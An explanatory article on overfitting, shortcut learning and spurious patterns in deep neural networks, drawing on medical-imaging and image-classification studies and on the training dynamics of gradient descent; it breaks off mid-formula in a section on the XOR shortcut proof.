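# Overfitting and hidden spurious patterns in deep neural networks

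## Overfitting, spurious patterns and the tests that miss them

Overfitting occurs when a machine learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new examples from the same source. People also use the word loosely for any model that looked good in development but disappointed in use, though many of those disappointments have other causes. The model may have relied on a spurious pattern, a feature that predicts the answer in the collected data but has no lasting connection with it. Or it may have reproduced a bias in the human decisions it was trained on. The usual check for overfitting is a test on examples set aside from the same collection, and a model with either of these other faults can get a perfect score on it.

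### Networks, training and error

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, into an output, such as a probability of disease. It does this in successive steps called layers, and a "deep" network has many of them. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using adjustable numbers called parameters, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results to the next layer. These results are the layer's activations for that input.

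To train a network, developers set its parameters to random values and run it on examples whose answers, or labels, they already have. A formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes through the examples, the network computes some rule that connects inputs with labels. The developers don't specify that rule, and nothing in the procedure favours the features a doctor would use over others that lower the loss equally well.

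Two quantities describe how good the rule is. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set them out for classification, where each answer is simply right or wrong. Call the trained model *h* and the set of training examples *S*. The training error is the share of those examples that the model gets wrong:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{number of examples in } S \text{ with } h(x) \neq y}{\text{number of examples in } S}$$

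The expected error is the probability that the model gets a new example wrong, where the new example comes from the same source *D* as the training data:

$$L_D(h) = P_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\,h(X) \neq Y\,]$$

The generalisation gap is the absolute difference between the expected error and the training error, $|L_D(h) - L_S(h)|$. Developers can't calculate the expected error directly, since that would require every case the source could produce, so they estimate it with a held-out test, using examples set aside from the same collection before training.

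A small gap between training and test error does not make a model good. A model too simple for its task underfits, which means it does about equally badly on the training examples and on new ones. *NN Generalization*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Isola, 2024), illustrates the opposite extreme, pure overfitting, with a filing cabinet that stores every training example with its answer. The cabinet is perfect on anything already filed and useless on everything else, so its training error is zero and its gap is as large as it can be.

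### A rule that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a hospital collects chest X-rays from 500 sick and 500 healthy patients. Sick patients often cannot leave their beds, so staff use a portable machine for 475 of them. They use it for only 25 of the healthy patients, and everyone else goes to a fixed machine. The two machines produce slightly different images. A network that can distinguish the images can follow the rule "portable means sick", which is right for 475 sick patients and 475 healthy ones, or 95% of the total.

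The table compares that rule with two others. The first uses core features, which are signs of disease in the lungs that stay predictive wherever the patient is, and it is right 85% of the time. The second is Isola's filing cabinet, which returns the stored answer for any patient on file and otherwise picks an answer at random with equal odds. The external test in the last column takes place at a second hospital, where everyone is X-rayed on a portable machine and half the patients are sick.

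| Rule | Training examples | Held-out test, same hospital | External test, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look the patient up, otherwise guess | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Portable means sick | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Signs of disease in the lungs | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The held-out test detects the model that memorised its training data, whose accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. It misses the model that relies on the portable machine, because the new patients come from the same wards and the staff have the same habits, so the rule is again right 95% of the time. This model's generalisation gap is zero, so by the definition above it is not overfitting. A developer who picks the model with the best held-out score will pick this one, even though it uses no information about the lungs. At the second hospital, it classifies every patient as sick and is right half the time.

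If accuracy on the first hospital's patients is the only score, the best possible rule ignores the lungs, and a network gains nothing by using both clues. Of the patients X-rayed on the portable machine, 95% are sick, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose the lung signs are 85% accurate for sick and healthy patients alike, and that their errors are unrelated to the choice of machine. Clear lungs then cut the odds of disease by a factor of 5.7, to a little more than 3 to 1, so the most accurate answer for a portable X-ray with clear lungs is still "sick".

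In *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) generalize from cases like this by sorting the features a model might use according to the data they work on. Overfitting features work on the training set but fail on held-out data. Shortcut features work on both but fail on data from a systematically different source. Intended features work on all three. The paper uses "shortcut learning" to mean relying on a spurious pattern instead of the features the task is about.

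Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had sorted them by location. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons are smaller, and no score on similar pictures can show which of these rules a network has learned. Their main recommendation is therefore to test networks routinely on systematically different data.

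However, passing an external test only rules out reliance on patterns that differ between the two hospitals. If the second hospital also reserved its portable machine for bedridden patients, the rule "portable means sick" would score about 95% there as well.

### When the labels are at fault

Copying biased past decisions is a different problem, and harder to test for. Suppose "sick" in the hospital's records means that a particular doctor diagnosed disease, and this doctor tended to dismiss women's symptoms. If a network learns to classify sick women as healthy, its predictions will match the records in training, in the held-out test, and at a second hospital whose doctors share the habit. The patient's sex does predict what these doctors write down, so it is not an accident of data collection like the portable machine. The problem is that the records differ from the patients' actual condition.

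The formula for expected error shows where each fault lies. Overfitting arises from a difference between the training examples *S* and their source *D*. With a spurious pattern, *S* represents *D* well, but the model is used on patients from a different source. With copied bias, even data from the right patients would not help, because the label *Y* is not what anyone wanted to predict. Detecting this requires a more accurate record of the truth, such as biopsy results instead of opinions.

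Real cases can combine these faults. Geirhos and colleagues list a résumé-screening algorithm biased towards men as an example of shortcut learning, but a tool trained on a company's past hiring may simply be repeating what the company did. The faults also need different remedies. More patients from the same hospital would help reduce memorisation but would not correct the portable-machine rule or the doctor's prejudice.

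### Patients on both sides of the test

Memorisation in the strict sense still happens, and a carelessly built held-out test can miss that too. Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, trained a network to flag 15 conditions from photographs of the back of the eye. They first split their 20,351 photographs at random, image by image, into training, validation (checks during development) and test sets. Some patients had contributed several photographs, so the same eye could be in both the training and test sets. The pattern of blood vessels in a retina is unique to each person and stable over time, so a network could use it to identify an eye and output its memorised label without assessing any disease.

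To measure the effect, the team used software to flag near-duplicate images, then trace the vessels in each photograph and group any two that shared at least 25 matching points. They put each group entirely into the training, validation or test set. Three newly trained versions of the model were then tested on 3,981 images under this stricter rule, and their scores fell on both main measures.

One of these is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5. (The rule "portable means sick" has an AUC of 0.95 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second, where it gives every patient the same score.) The average AUC across the conditions fell from 0.976 to 0.934.

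The other measure, macro-F1, fell much further, from 0.931 to 0.623. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a model raises 50 alarms, 40 of them correct, and there were 80 true cases to find, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each condition, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Under the stricter split, the network did badly on three rare conditions, with F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.42 for hypertensive retinopathy (damage from high blood pressure), lupus and atherosclerosis. Hypertensive retinopathy had 49 training photographs, and the network had scored an F1 of 0.94 on it when patients could appear on both sides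 of the split. Glaucoma had far more examples, and its AUC rose from 0.979 under the original split to 0.995 under the stricter one.

Vasilev and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network had memorised patients, which seems right for the AUC. The fall in F1 is harder to interpret because regrouping the photographs also changed the mix of conditions in each set, and F1 is much more sensitive to that mix than AUC. Even the lower scores may reflect some memorisation, because the software could fail to match two photographs of the same patient when a cataract hid the vessels.

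In the original training run, the errors on the training and validation images stayed close together throughout, and the paper takes this as a sign that the network was not overfitting. But if the validation images show eyes from the training set, the two errors will stay close whether the network has learned to recognise diseases or individual patients. The generalisation gap is informative only when the validation examples are independent of the training set.

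The team also tested the system on 68 cases from a clinic, where its accuracy was 64.7% (95% confidence interval 53% to 77%). Memorisation cannot fully explain this low accuracy. Just over half of the clinic patients had no disease, compared with about a fifth of the internal test set, and the team roughly estimates that this difference alone could have lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. They also suspect that the network uses a shortcut for cataract, which had the highest AUC (0.997). A clouded lens blurs the whole photograph, and the network may be detecting the blur.

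### Random labels and double descent

Very large networks might be expected to do badly on new examples, because they can memorise their training data. Many are overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit every training example. Classical statistical theory gives guarantees about the gap between training error and error on new examples only when a model's capacity, its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels, is small compared with the amount of data. Textbooks described error on new examples as a U-shaped curve. As a model grows, this error first falls, because the model can express more of the real structure, and then rises, because it begins to fit noise.

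Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this picture fitted practice badly. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones, which removed any relationship between image and label. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing gives with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images and scored between 86% and 89% on the test images. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, another network fitted 95.2% of its random labels.

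A network with the capacity to memorise its training data can still learn patterns that apply to new data when it is given real labels. Neither its size nor the usual forms of regularisation determine which it does. Regularisation techniques discourage complicated solutions, for instance by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. Zhang and colleagues found that these techniques improved test accuracy by a few points at most in some networks and somewhat more in others, and that networks without them could still predict well.

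Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed a curve that accounts for both the textbook pattern and modern practice. As a model grows, its error on new examples follows the textbook U-shaped curve up to the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit every training example. The error peaks there and then falls a second time, often below its earlier minimum. They named the curve "double descent" after this second fall. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network, with its first layer fixed at random values, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With 10,000 features, the model fitted the training images exactly but could not classify new ones at all. With many more features, it classified new images better than the best of the small models.

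Their explanation is based on the number of available solutions. At the threshold, a model has barely enough freedom to pass through every data point, so it has to bend sharply. A much larger model can pass through the same points in many ways, some of them smooth, and the fitting method in this experiment selected the solution with the smallest coefficients. In a toy problem with ten data points, the coefficients had a total size of about 695 for a model with 40 features and about 159 for one with 4,000. Belkin and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training steers full networks towards smooth solutions in the same way, and their results were consistent with this.

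Double descent caused great excitement, and its standing is now more modest. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that with suitable regularisation one no longer expects the second descent, and that it generally does not show up when researchers scale up language models. It appears most strongly when some of the training labels are wrong, according to a summary of earlier experiments in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025). Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces both double descent and the harmless fitting of noise with simple linear models, and argues that decades-old theory covers them. One of the older results he relies on says that, for errors between 0 and 1 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

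$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *P(h)* is the weight that one assigns to each possible model *h* before seeing the data. If simpler models get larger weights, a huge network has a good guarantee when its learned rule compresses into a small file, no matter how many other rules it could have expressed.

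Sterkenburg and colleagues find explanations based on the simplicity of individual models unsatisfying. Simplicity depends on the language of description, so a rule that is short in one encoding can be long in another. As Wilson himself says, the inequality holds for any weights fixed in advance, but it gives only a weak guarantee unless those weights favour the model that training finds. To expect rules that are "simple" in some particular sense to suit photographs of cats is therefore to make an assumption about the world, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling it Occam's razor conceals this. The theory is also limited in scope. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that most results on harmless overfitting in neural networks concern data with far more dimensions than examples.

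The old warning about overfitting still holds in some cases. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. They used between 512 and 8,192 photographs of faces, and networks with about 29,000 to 240 million parameters. The error fell again after a peak but settled above its earlier minimum, and the networks moved closer to reproducing their training images. Large networks still gave the best results when the team stopped training early.

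All of this work concerns the generalisation gap on test examples from the same source as the training data. A network could therefore reach the low test error at the bottom of the second descent by recognising portable X-ray machines. Separate experiments address whether larger networks rely more on such spurious patterns.

### The tank detector

The worry about spurious patterns is older than deep learning, and for decades it spread mainly through one story. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classified all its training photographs correctly, as well as all the photographs the researchers had held back for testing. But it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. Someone eventually noticed that the researchers' photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the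 network had learned to recognise the weather.

The tank story probably never happened. The writer Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original source for any of them. The earliest published versions date from the start of the 1990s, and Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, critics of AI research, were already calling the story a legend in a 1992 article. The versions also contradict each other. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the network picks up on clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. In some versions, the photos with tanks are the sunny ones.

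The story may come from two real events. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had attended a talk on a tank-detecting network and suggested from the audience that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall built a system in the early 1960s to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and by Kanal's account it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their method removed overall brightness from the images, so this system could hardly have made the mistake in the story. Branwen guesses that Fredkin was questioning this project and that people later retold his question as fact. That is plausible, but no document connects Fredkin's question to the project. The case that the story is a legend rests mostly on its missing source and its contradictions,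 which are strong but not conclusive evidence.

Versions of the story also confuse overfitting with learning a spurious pattern. In some, the network fails on photographs held back from the original set, which would be overfitting. In others, it passes that test but fails on photographs from a new source, as a network relying on a spurious pattern would.

Branwen also concludes that the story exaggerates the danger. If spurious patterns often made deployed systems useless, people would have real examples to cite and would not need a fictional one. Some evidence supports this view. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested image classifiers on collections of photographs other than the ones they were trained on. A car detector's performance dropped from 57% to 36% when it moved from ImageNet to a rival collection, but performance did not fall to nearly nothing in any pairing. The classifiers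 had learned patterns specific to their training collection, but also something about cars. A partial failure like this is less dramatic than the one in the tank story and much easier to overlook, because the model is still right often enough to seem sound.

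## Knee X-rays that seem to show who drinks beer

Nobody has found the experiment behind the tank story, but a team at Dartmouth Health deliberately ran a similar one. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained neural networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid beer and which avoid refried beans. The team chose these tasks because a knee X-ray should not contain information about either habit. The networks still beat chance, with an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

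The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports that the team used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites. The labels came from what patients said about their diet when they enrolled.

The team trained a separate ResNet18 for each of the two foods. ResNet18 is a small, standard design with 18 layers that was already old by 2024. It is a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the whole image to detect local patterns such as edges and textures.

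### What an AUC of 0.73 means

For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who avoids beer and one who doesn't, the network gives the first a higher score 73% of the time. Some press coverage, including a ZME Science article, reported this as "73% accuracy", which is a different quantity.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 patients avoid beer, and that the network's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.73, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would flag about 134 of the 200 abstainers as abstainers, but also about 266 of the 800 drinkers. About two out of three flagged patients would therefore be drinkers. The network would be right about 67% of the time, while someone who assumed that everybody drinks beer would be right 80% of the time.

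A score like this is of little use for judging individuals, but it would be unremarkable in a medical journal. *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* describes a model that predicts whether a patient's knee arthritis will get worse, which an X-ray could plausibly show. The model had an AUC of 0.808 on test images from the same collection and 0.709 on patients from an outside hospital. The tasks are too different to rank the models by these scores, but a reader couldn't tell from the 0.73 alone that the beer result is absurd.

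The result was not a fluke either; Hill and colleagues attribute their scores to real regularities in the collection. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a later medical article, cites the beans experiment shortly after warning that convolutional networks can find patterns in random numbers. That is a different fault, because a network that has memorised random labels does no better than guessing on new examples.

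### Tracing the result to confounders

To find those regularities, the team tested what else a network could learn from the X-rays. According to ZME Science, networks identified the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and the patient's race with 92.1%. They could also predict the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the year the image was taken. Koback, Hill and colleagues had already identified the clinic with over 95% accuracy in a separate paper on the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024). They also found that patients and their outcomes differed significantly between clinics.

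Some of these clues are easy to see, such as the position of a label or the blacked-out areas that hide patients' details, but others are not. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that researchers have predicted race from several kinds of medical image in which human experts cannot detect it.

The patient's sex, the clinic and the make of the X-ray machine can all act as confounders. If men and women drink different amounts of beer, or if habits vary from city to city, then anything in the image that reveals the patient's sex or the clinic also helps to predict beer drinking. Sex is a feature of the patient's body, unlike the make of the machine, but neither is an effect of drinking beer. Body size can also be a confounder, and models can estimate it from X-rays, according to *RoentMod*, a paper on chest images. If beer drinkers tend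 to be heavier, a network could use body size to predict beer drinking without detecting anything specific to beer.

Hill and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this explanation. In a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, they caution that a model's ability to learn a variable doesn't mean it uses that variable when trained for another task. The 98.2% for clinical site therefore shows that the information was available to the beer network, but not how much the network relied on it. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) similarly notes that research on age, sex and race in medical images mostly shows that networks can predict these attributes, and leaves open whether they use them to predict disease. The case against the beer network rests partly on the lack of any plausible alternative.

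### Why removing one clue barely helps

The team also tried to remove the clues, but Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls the attempts "only marginally successful". When the researchers removed the influence of the site or the manufacturer, the models used other subtle patterns. Hill described this as the network learning a clue it had previously ignored. The paper concludes that pre-processing the images cannot simply remove or adjust the features responsible.

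Some arithmetic shows why this is so hard. Suppose a network has several equally strong clues, each following a bell curve of the same width among drinkers and abstainers, and suppose the clues are unrelated to each other within each group. If one clue alone gives an AUC of AUC₁, the best combination of *k* clues gives an AUC of AUCₖ, where

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_k) = \sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)$$

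Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Six weak clues, each with an AUC of 0.60, together give an AUC of 0.73. Completely removing one clue lowers the AUC only to 0.71, and removing a second lowers it to 0.69.

Real clues also overlap. The make of the X-ray machine helps to identify the clinic, so erasing the clinic's label from the image leaves much of the same information behind. When clues overlap, it takes more of them to reach 0.73, but removing any one lowers the score even less.

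Hill and colleagues conclude that researchers need much stronger evidence before announcing that a network has discovered a new medical signal in an image. Schilling, the senior author, thinks this matters more in some fields than in others. A Maine Public story, also published by Ocean State Media as *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be 'Double-Edged Sword' in Medical Research*, quotes him as saying that if a model detects credit card fraud, nobody cares why it flagged a transaction. That seems right as long as the clues it uses keep working. A medical discovery is different because the claim is about the reason for the prediction.

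### Confident from a tenth of the picture

A few years earlier, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Amazon had asked how much of a picture a network needs for tasks it is supposed to be good at. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues defined "overinterpretation" as a network finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person.

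Their method looks for a sufficient input subset, a small set of pixels *S* that keeps the network confident when everything else is covered:

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here $x_S$ is the image with only those pixels showing, $f_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to class *c*, and τ is a chosen threshold such as 0.9. For the small CIFAR-10 images, the search covers each remaining pixel in turn with the dataset's average colour, then permanently covers the one that lowers the network's confidence least. It repeats this until every pixel is covered, then uncovers them in reverse order until the network's confidence reaches the threshold.

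This method would take about 4 billion runs of the network for an ImageNet picture of 89,401 pixels. The team instead used the gradient to estimate how covering each pixel would affect the network's confidence, and covered 100 pixels at a time.

On CIFAR-10, less than 5% of an image's pixels were enough, on average, for a network to classify it with 99% confidence. On ImageNet, a standard network called Inception v3 needed about 9% for 90% confidence. In a pizza image, these pixels mostly showed the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. In a sample of 1,000 images, the pixels clustered along the image borders, although the objects are usually near the centre.

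The claim that networks can recognise pictures from their borders alone comes from this work, but it is an exaggeration. MIT EECS's own account, *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, describes the networks as "using primarily image borders". But the search chose a different set of pixels for each picture, and those pixels could be anywhere in it.

The location of the pixels also depends partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues' gradient method selected pixels much more concentrated at the edges than their pixel-by-pixel method had. One cluster along the bottom edge in the earlier results came from the way the search broke ties. They reply that every subset passed the confidence test, whichever method found it. This shows that the border pixels are enough for the network to make a confident prediction, but not that it depends on them when it has the whole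 picture.

### Why border pixels can be valid evidence

Border pixels can carry real information about the answer. People photograph pandas among bamboo and traffic lights against the sky, so a patch of green near the edge makes some classes more likely and others less likely. Many such hints add up, as the clinic and the machine do in a knee X-ray. Because the held-out test images come from the same collection as the training images, a network that uses these hints will do well on the benchmark, just as the rule "portable means sick" does well at the first hospital.

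Carter and colleagues tested this by training new networks on the selected pixels alone. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 networks trained on only 5% of each image's pixels scored 95.0% on test images reduced the same way, compared with 95.2% for networks trained and tested on full images. Four people classified 19.2% of such fragments correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, Inception v3 scored 71.4% with a selected 10% of the pixels and 77.2% with all of them.

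The ImageNet result is less surprising given that networks trained on a random tenth of the pixels scored 64.5%. Random pixels are spread over the whole picture, including the object, so they preserve a coarse version of it.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues later identified a more serious problem in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). They showed that the choice of pixels can reveal an image's class even without the pixels' colours. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels that other methods had marked as important. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

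Rong and colleagues studied other ways of selecting pixels, but the MIT experiment could have the same leak, since its search chose pixels to support the first network's answer and replaced the rest with a fixed value. One of the MIT results suggests that it does. ResNet20, which is much smaller than ResNet18 despite its name, scored 92.5% when trained on full images but 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 had selected. The higher score almost exactly matches the ResNet18's own accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the selected pixels conveyed the larger network's prediction. If so, the high scores on CIFAR-10 overstate how much evidence those pixels contain by themselves.

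It is also unclear what a sufficient subset explains. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) applied the gradient search to vision transformers, a newer type of image network, using four ImageNet pictures and five randomly chosen labels, such as "shovel". For every combination of picture and label, it found a sparse set of pixels that made the network more than 90% confident in the random label. Because the search can produce confidence in a random label, the pixels it finds don't necessarily reveal why the network gave its original answer.

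### Testing networks on backgrounds

A more direct test is to remove the object from the image and see whether the network can still identify it from the rest. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) did this with 35 ImageNet models, and all of them identified the missing object more often than the 0.1% expected by chance. This supports the broader MIT claim that backgrounds contain usable evidence, without searching for pixels that happen to support it.

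Even tiny pieces of background can be informative. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a network that was trained only on seemingly blank crops of 20 by 20 pixels and reached 87.8% accuracy, where chance was 3.57%. A network trained on whole images might ignore the same information, because it would have other things to learn from.

Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four standard networks on whole images from eight plant and farming datasets, then tested them on small patches from the corners and centre. Average accuracy on the patches was above chance for six of the datasets. For one of these six, where the task is to tell crops from weeds, average accuracy was 91.1% on patches and 92.2% on whole images.

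Much of that apparent success came from uneven class sizes. If 90% of the pictures show the same class, a network that names that class for every uninformative patch will be right 90% of the time. When the team tested the four crop-and-weed networks on equal numbers of pictures from each class, two fell to about 50%, which is chance level. In a dataset of Australian weeds, accuracy on patches had been 51.7%, compared with 11.1% for chance, but balancing the classes removed nearly all of that advantage.

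The strongest remaining effect was in OpenSprayer, a set of field photographs for deciding where to spray weeds. Accuracy on patches averaged 70.2%, and balancing the two classes reduced it only modestly. Some patches, especially those from the centre, may have contained parts of the plants, so the networks may not have relied on the background alone.

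## Why training settles on the misleading pattern

Except for the knee X-rays, the images in these experiments also showed what the network was supposed to recognise, so it could have learned the intended task. But training often settles on a misleading clue because gradient descent makes whatever change lowers the loss fastest at that moment, and learning a simple clue that is usually right lowers the loss sooner than learning a complicated one that is always right.

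### Gradient descent, one step at a time

The computer calculates how fast the loss on a batch of examples would change if each parameter alone rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradient. The computer then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by its rate of change times a setting called the learning rate. The method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, when each step uses a small random batch.

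*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a model small enough to follow by hand. Each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two inputs. The core input is $\beta_c y$, which always points to the right label. The spurious input is $\beta_s a$, where *a* equals *y* with probability α. Each β is a feature's strength, or how large it appears in the input. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at zero.

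On the first step, the core weight grows in proportion to $\beta_c$. The spurious weight grows in proportion to $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$, because the examples where the clue is wrong cancel out some of those where it is right. The spurious weight therefore grows faster whenever

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

In the paper's experiments, the model's behaviour on the exceptions changed as this condition predicts.

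Suppose the spurious clue, like the portable X-ray machine, is right 95% of the time and is three times as strong as the core feature. Its weight initially grows 2.7 times as fast as the core feature's. With the logistic loss, a standard choice for two-way classification, and a learning rate of 0.1, ten training steps, each using the whole dataset, reduce the average loss from 0.69 to 0.20. The model then assigns the correct answer a probability of 88% when the clue is right, but only 18% when it is wrong.

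After that, progress is slow because each example moves the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer. For cases that fit the clue, this probability has fallen from 50% to 12%, so they now hardly raise the core weight, even though the core feature is right for them too. Further growth depends mainly on the exceptions, which make up only 5% of the data, so the core weight takes more than 200 steps to grow large enough for the model to classify them correctly.

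### Simplicity bias

The core feature in this example is weak but no more complicated than the spurious one. In real tasks, the core feature is usually more complicated. For example, recognising a diseased lung takes far more computation than recognising a bright marker. Training tends to find simple rules even when more complicated ones would fit the data as well or better, a tendency called simplicity bias.

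Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2020 experiment, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. They joined each handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car and each handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck, so either half of the combined image was enough to identify the class. The networks they trained relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph for another did not change the answer. Larger networks, regularisation and combinations of several networks all gave the same result, although the 2026 paper finds that such networks do pick up information from the photographs internally.

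Networks also learn simple statistics before complicated ones, according to *Position* (2026), an overview of research on how networks change during training. Image classifiers first learn how the averages of the classes differ, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more intricate relationships. Language models start by predicting words according to how common they are, and early in training learn which word tends to follow which. *Position* cautions that training may favour frequent patterns rather than simplicity itself, and that the patterns that occur often in nature, or in the data people collect, may happen to be simple.

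*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) compares learning to compressing a file that contains a rule and a list of corrections for the cases the rule gets wrong. A simple rule takes less space, but its list of corrections grows with the data. If a shortcut is right 95% of the time, the corrections take up about 0.29 bits per example. A perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to write down therefore makes the file smaller only above roughly 3,500 examples. In the paper's experiments, networks switched from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor would. More data therefore helps when the complex feature is reliable, but limiting the data can keep a network from learning a complex feature that is unreliable.

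### A shortcut in the XOR problem

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small network can end up relying completely on a shortcut. In its setup, the true answer is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. A third input, the spurious one, agrees with the true answer in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The other inputs are random noise.

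The table shows 400 examples with λ at 5%.

| First input | Second input | True answer | Examples with spurious input +1 | Examples with spurious input −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 5 | 95 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 95 | 5 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 95 | 5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 5 | 95 |

The first input is +1 in 200 examples, and the true answer is +1 in half of them, so this input alone doesn't help predict the answer. The same is true of the second input. The spurious input is also +1 in 200 examples, but the true answer is +1 in 190 of those. If a model adds up weighted inputs and starts with all its weights at zero, the first step of gradient descent increases the weight on the spurious input but leaves the weights on both true inputs at zero, because the four rows cancel out for those inputs.

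To compute XOR, a model has to combine the two true inputs, and the network in the proof can do this with its two layers. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies all *d* inputs by its own weights and adds them up. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, which is written $\sigma(u) = \max(0, u)$. The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by one more number, the neuron's output weight, and averages the results. Four neurons are enough for XOR, one for each row of the table:

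$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(x_1 - x_2) + \sigma(x_2 - x_1) - \sigma(x_1 + x_2) - \sigma(-x_1 - x_2)\big]$$

For the second row, where the inputs are +1 and −1, only the first term is above zero, and the result is +1.

Training starts from small random weights and draws new examples at every step. Memorising them therefore doesn't help the network, and any failure has a cause other than overfitting.

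### How the shortcut wins

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases. During Phase Ia, which is very short, every neuron's weight on the spurious input takes the same sign as its output weight. For example, a neuron with a positive output weight pushes the network's answer towards +1, which lowers the loss if the neuron responds to a spurious input of +1.

In Phase Ib, the spurious weight grows exponentially. So does the signal, the part of a neuron's weights that matches one of the rows of the XOR solution, but it has a much worse start. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the changes at each step are

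$$\Delta w_{\text{spurious}} \approx \eta\,\big(|w_{\text{spurious}}| + \theta\big) \qquad\qquad \Delta w_{\text{signal}} \lesssim \eta\left(w_{\text{signal}} + \frac{\theta}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

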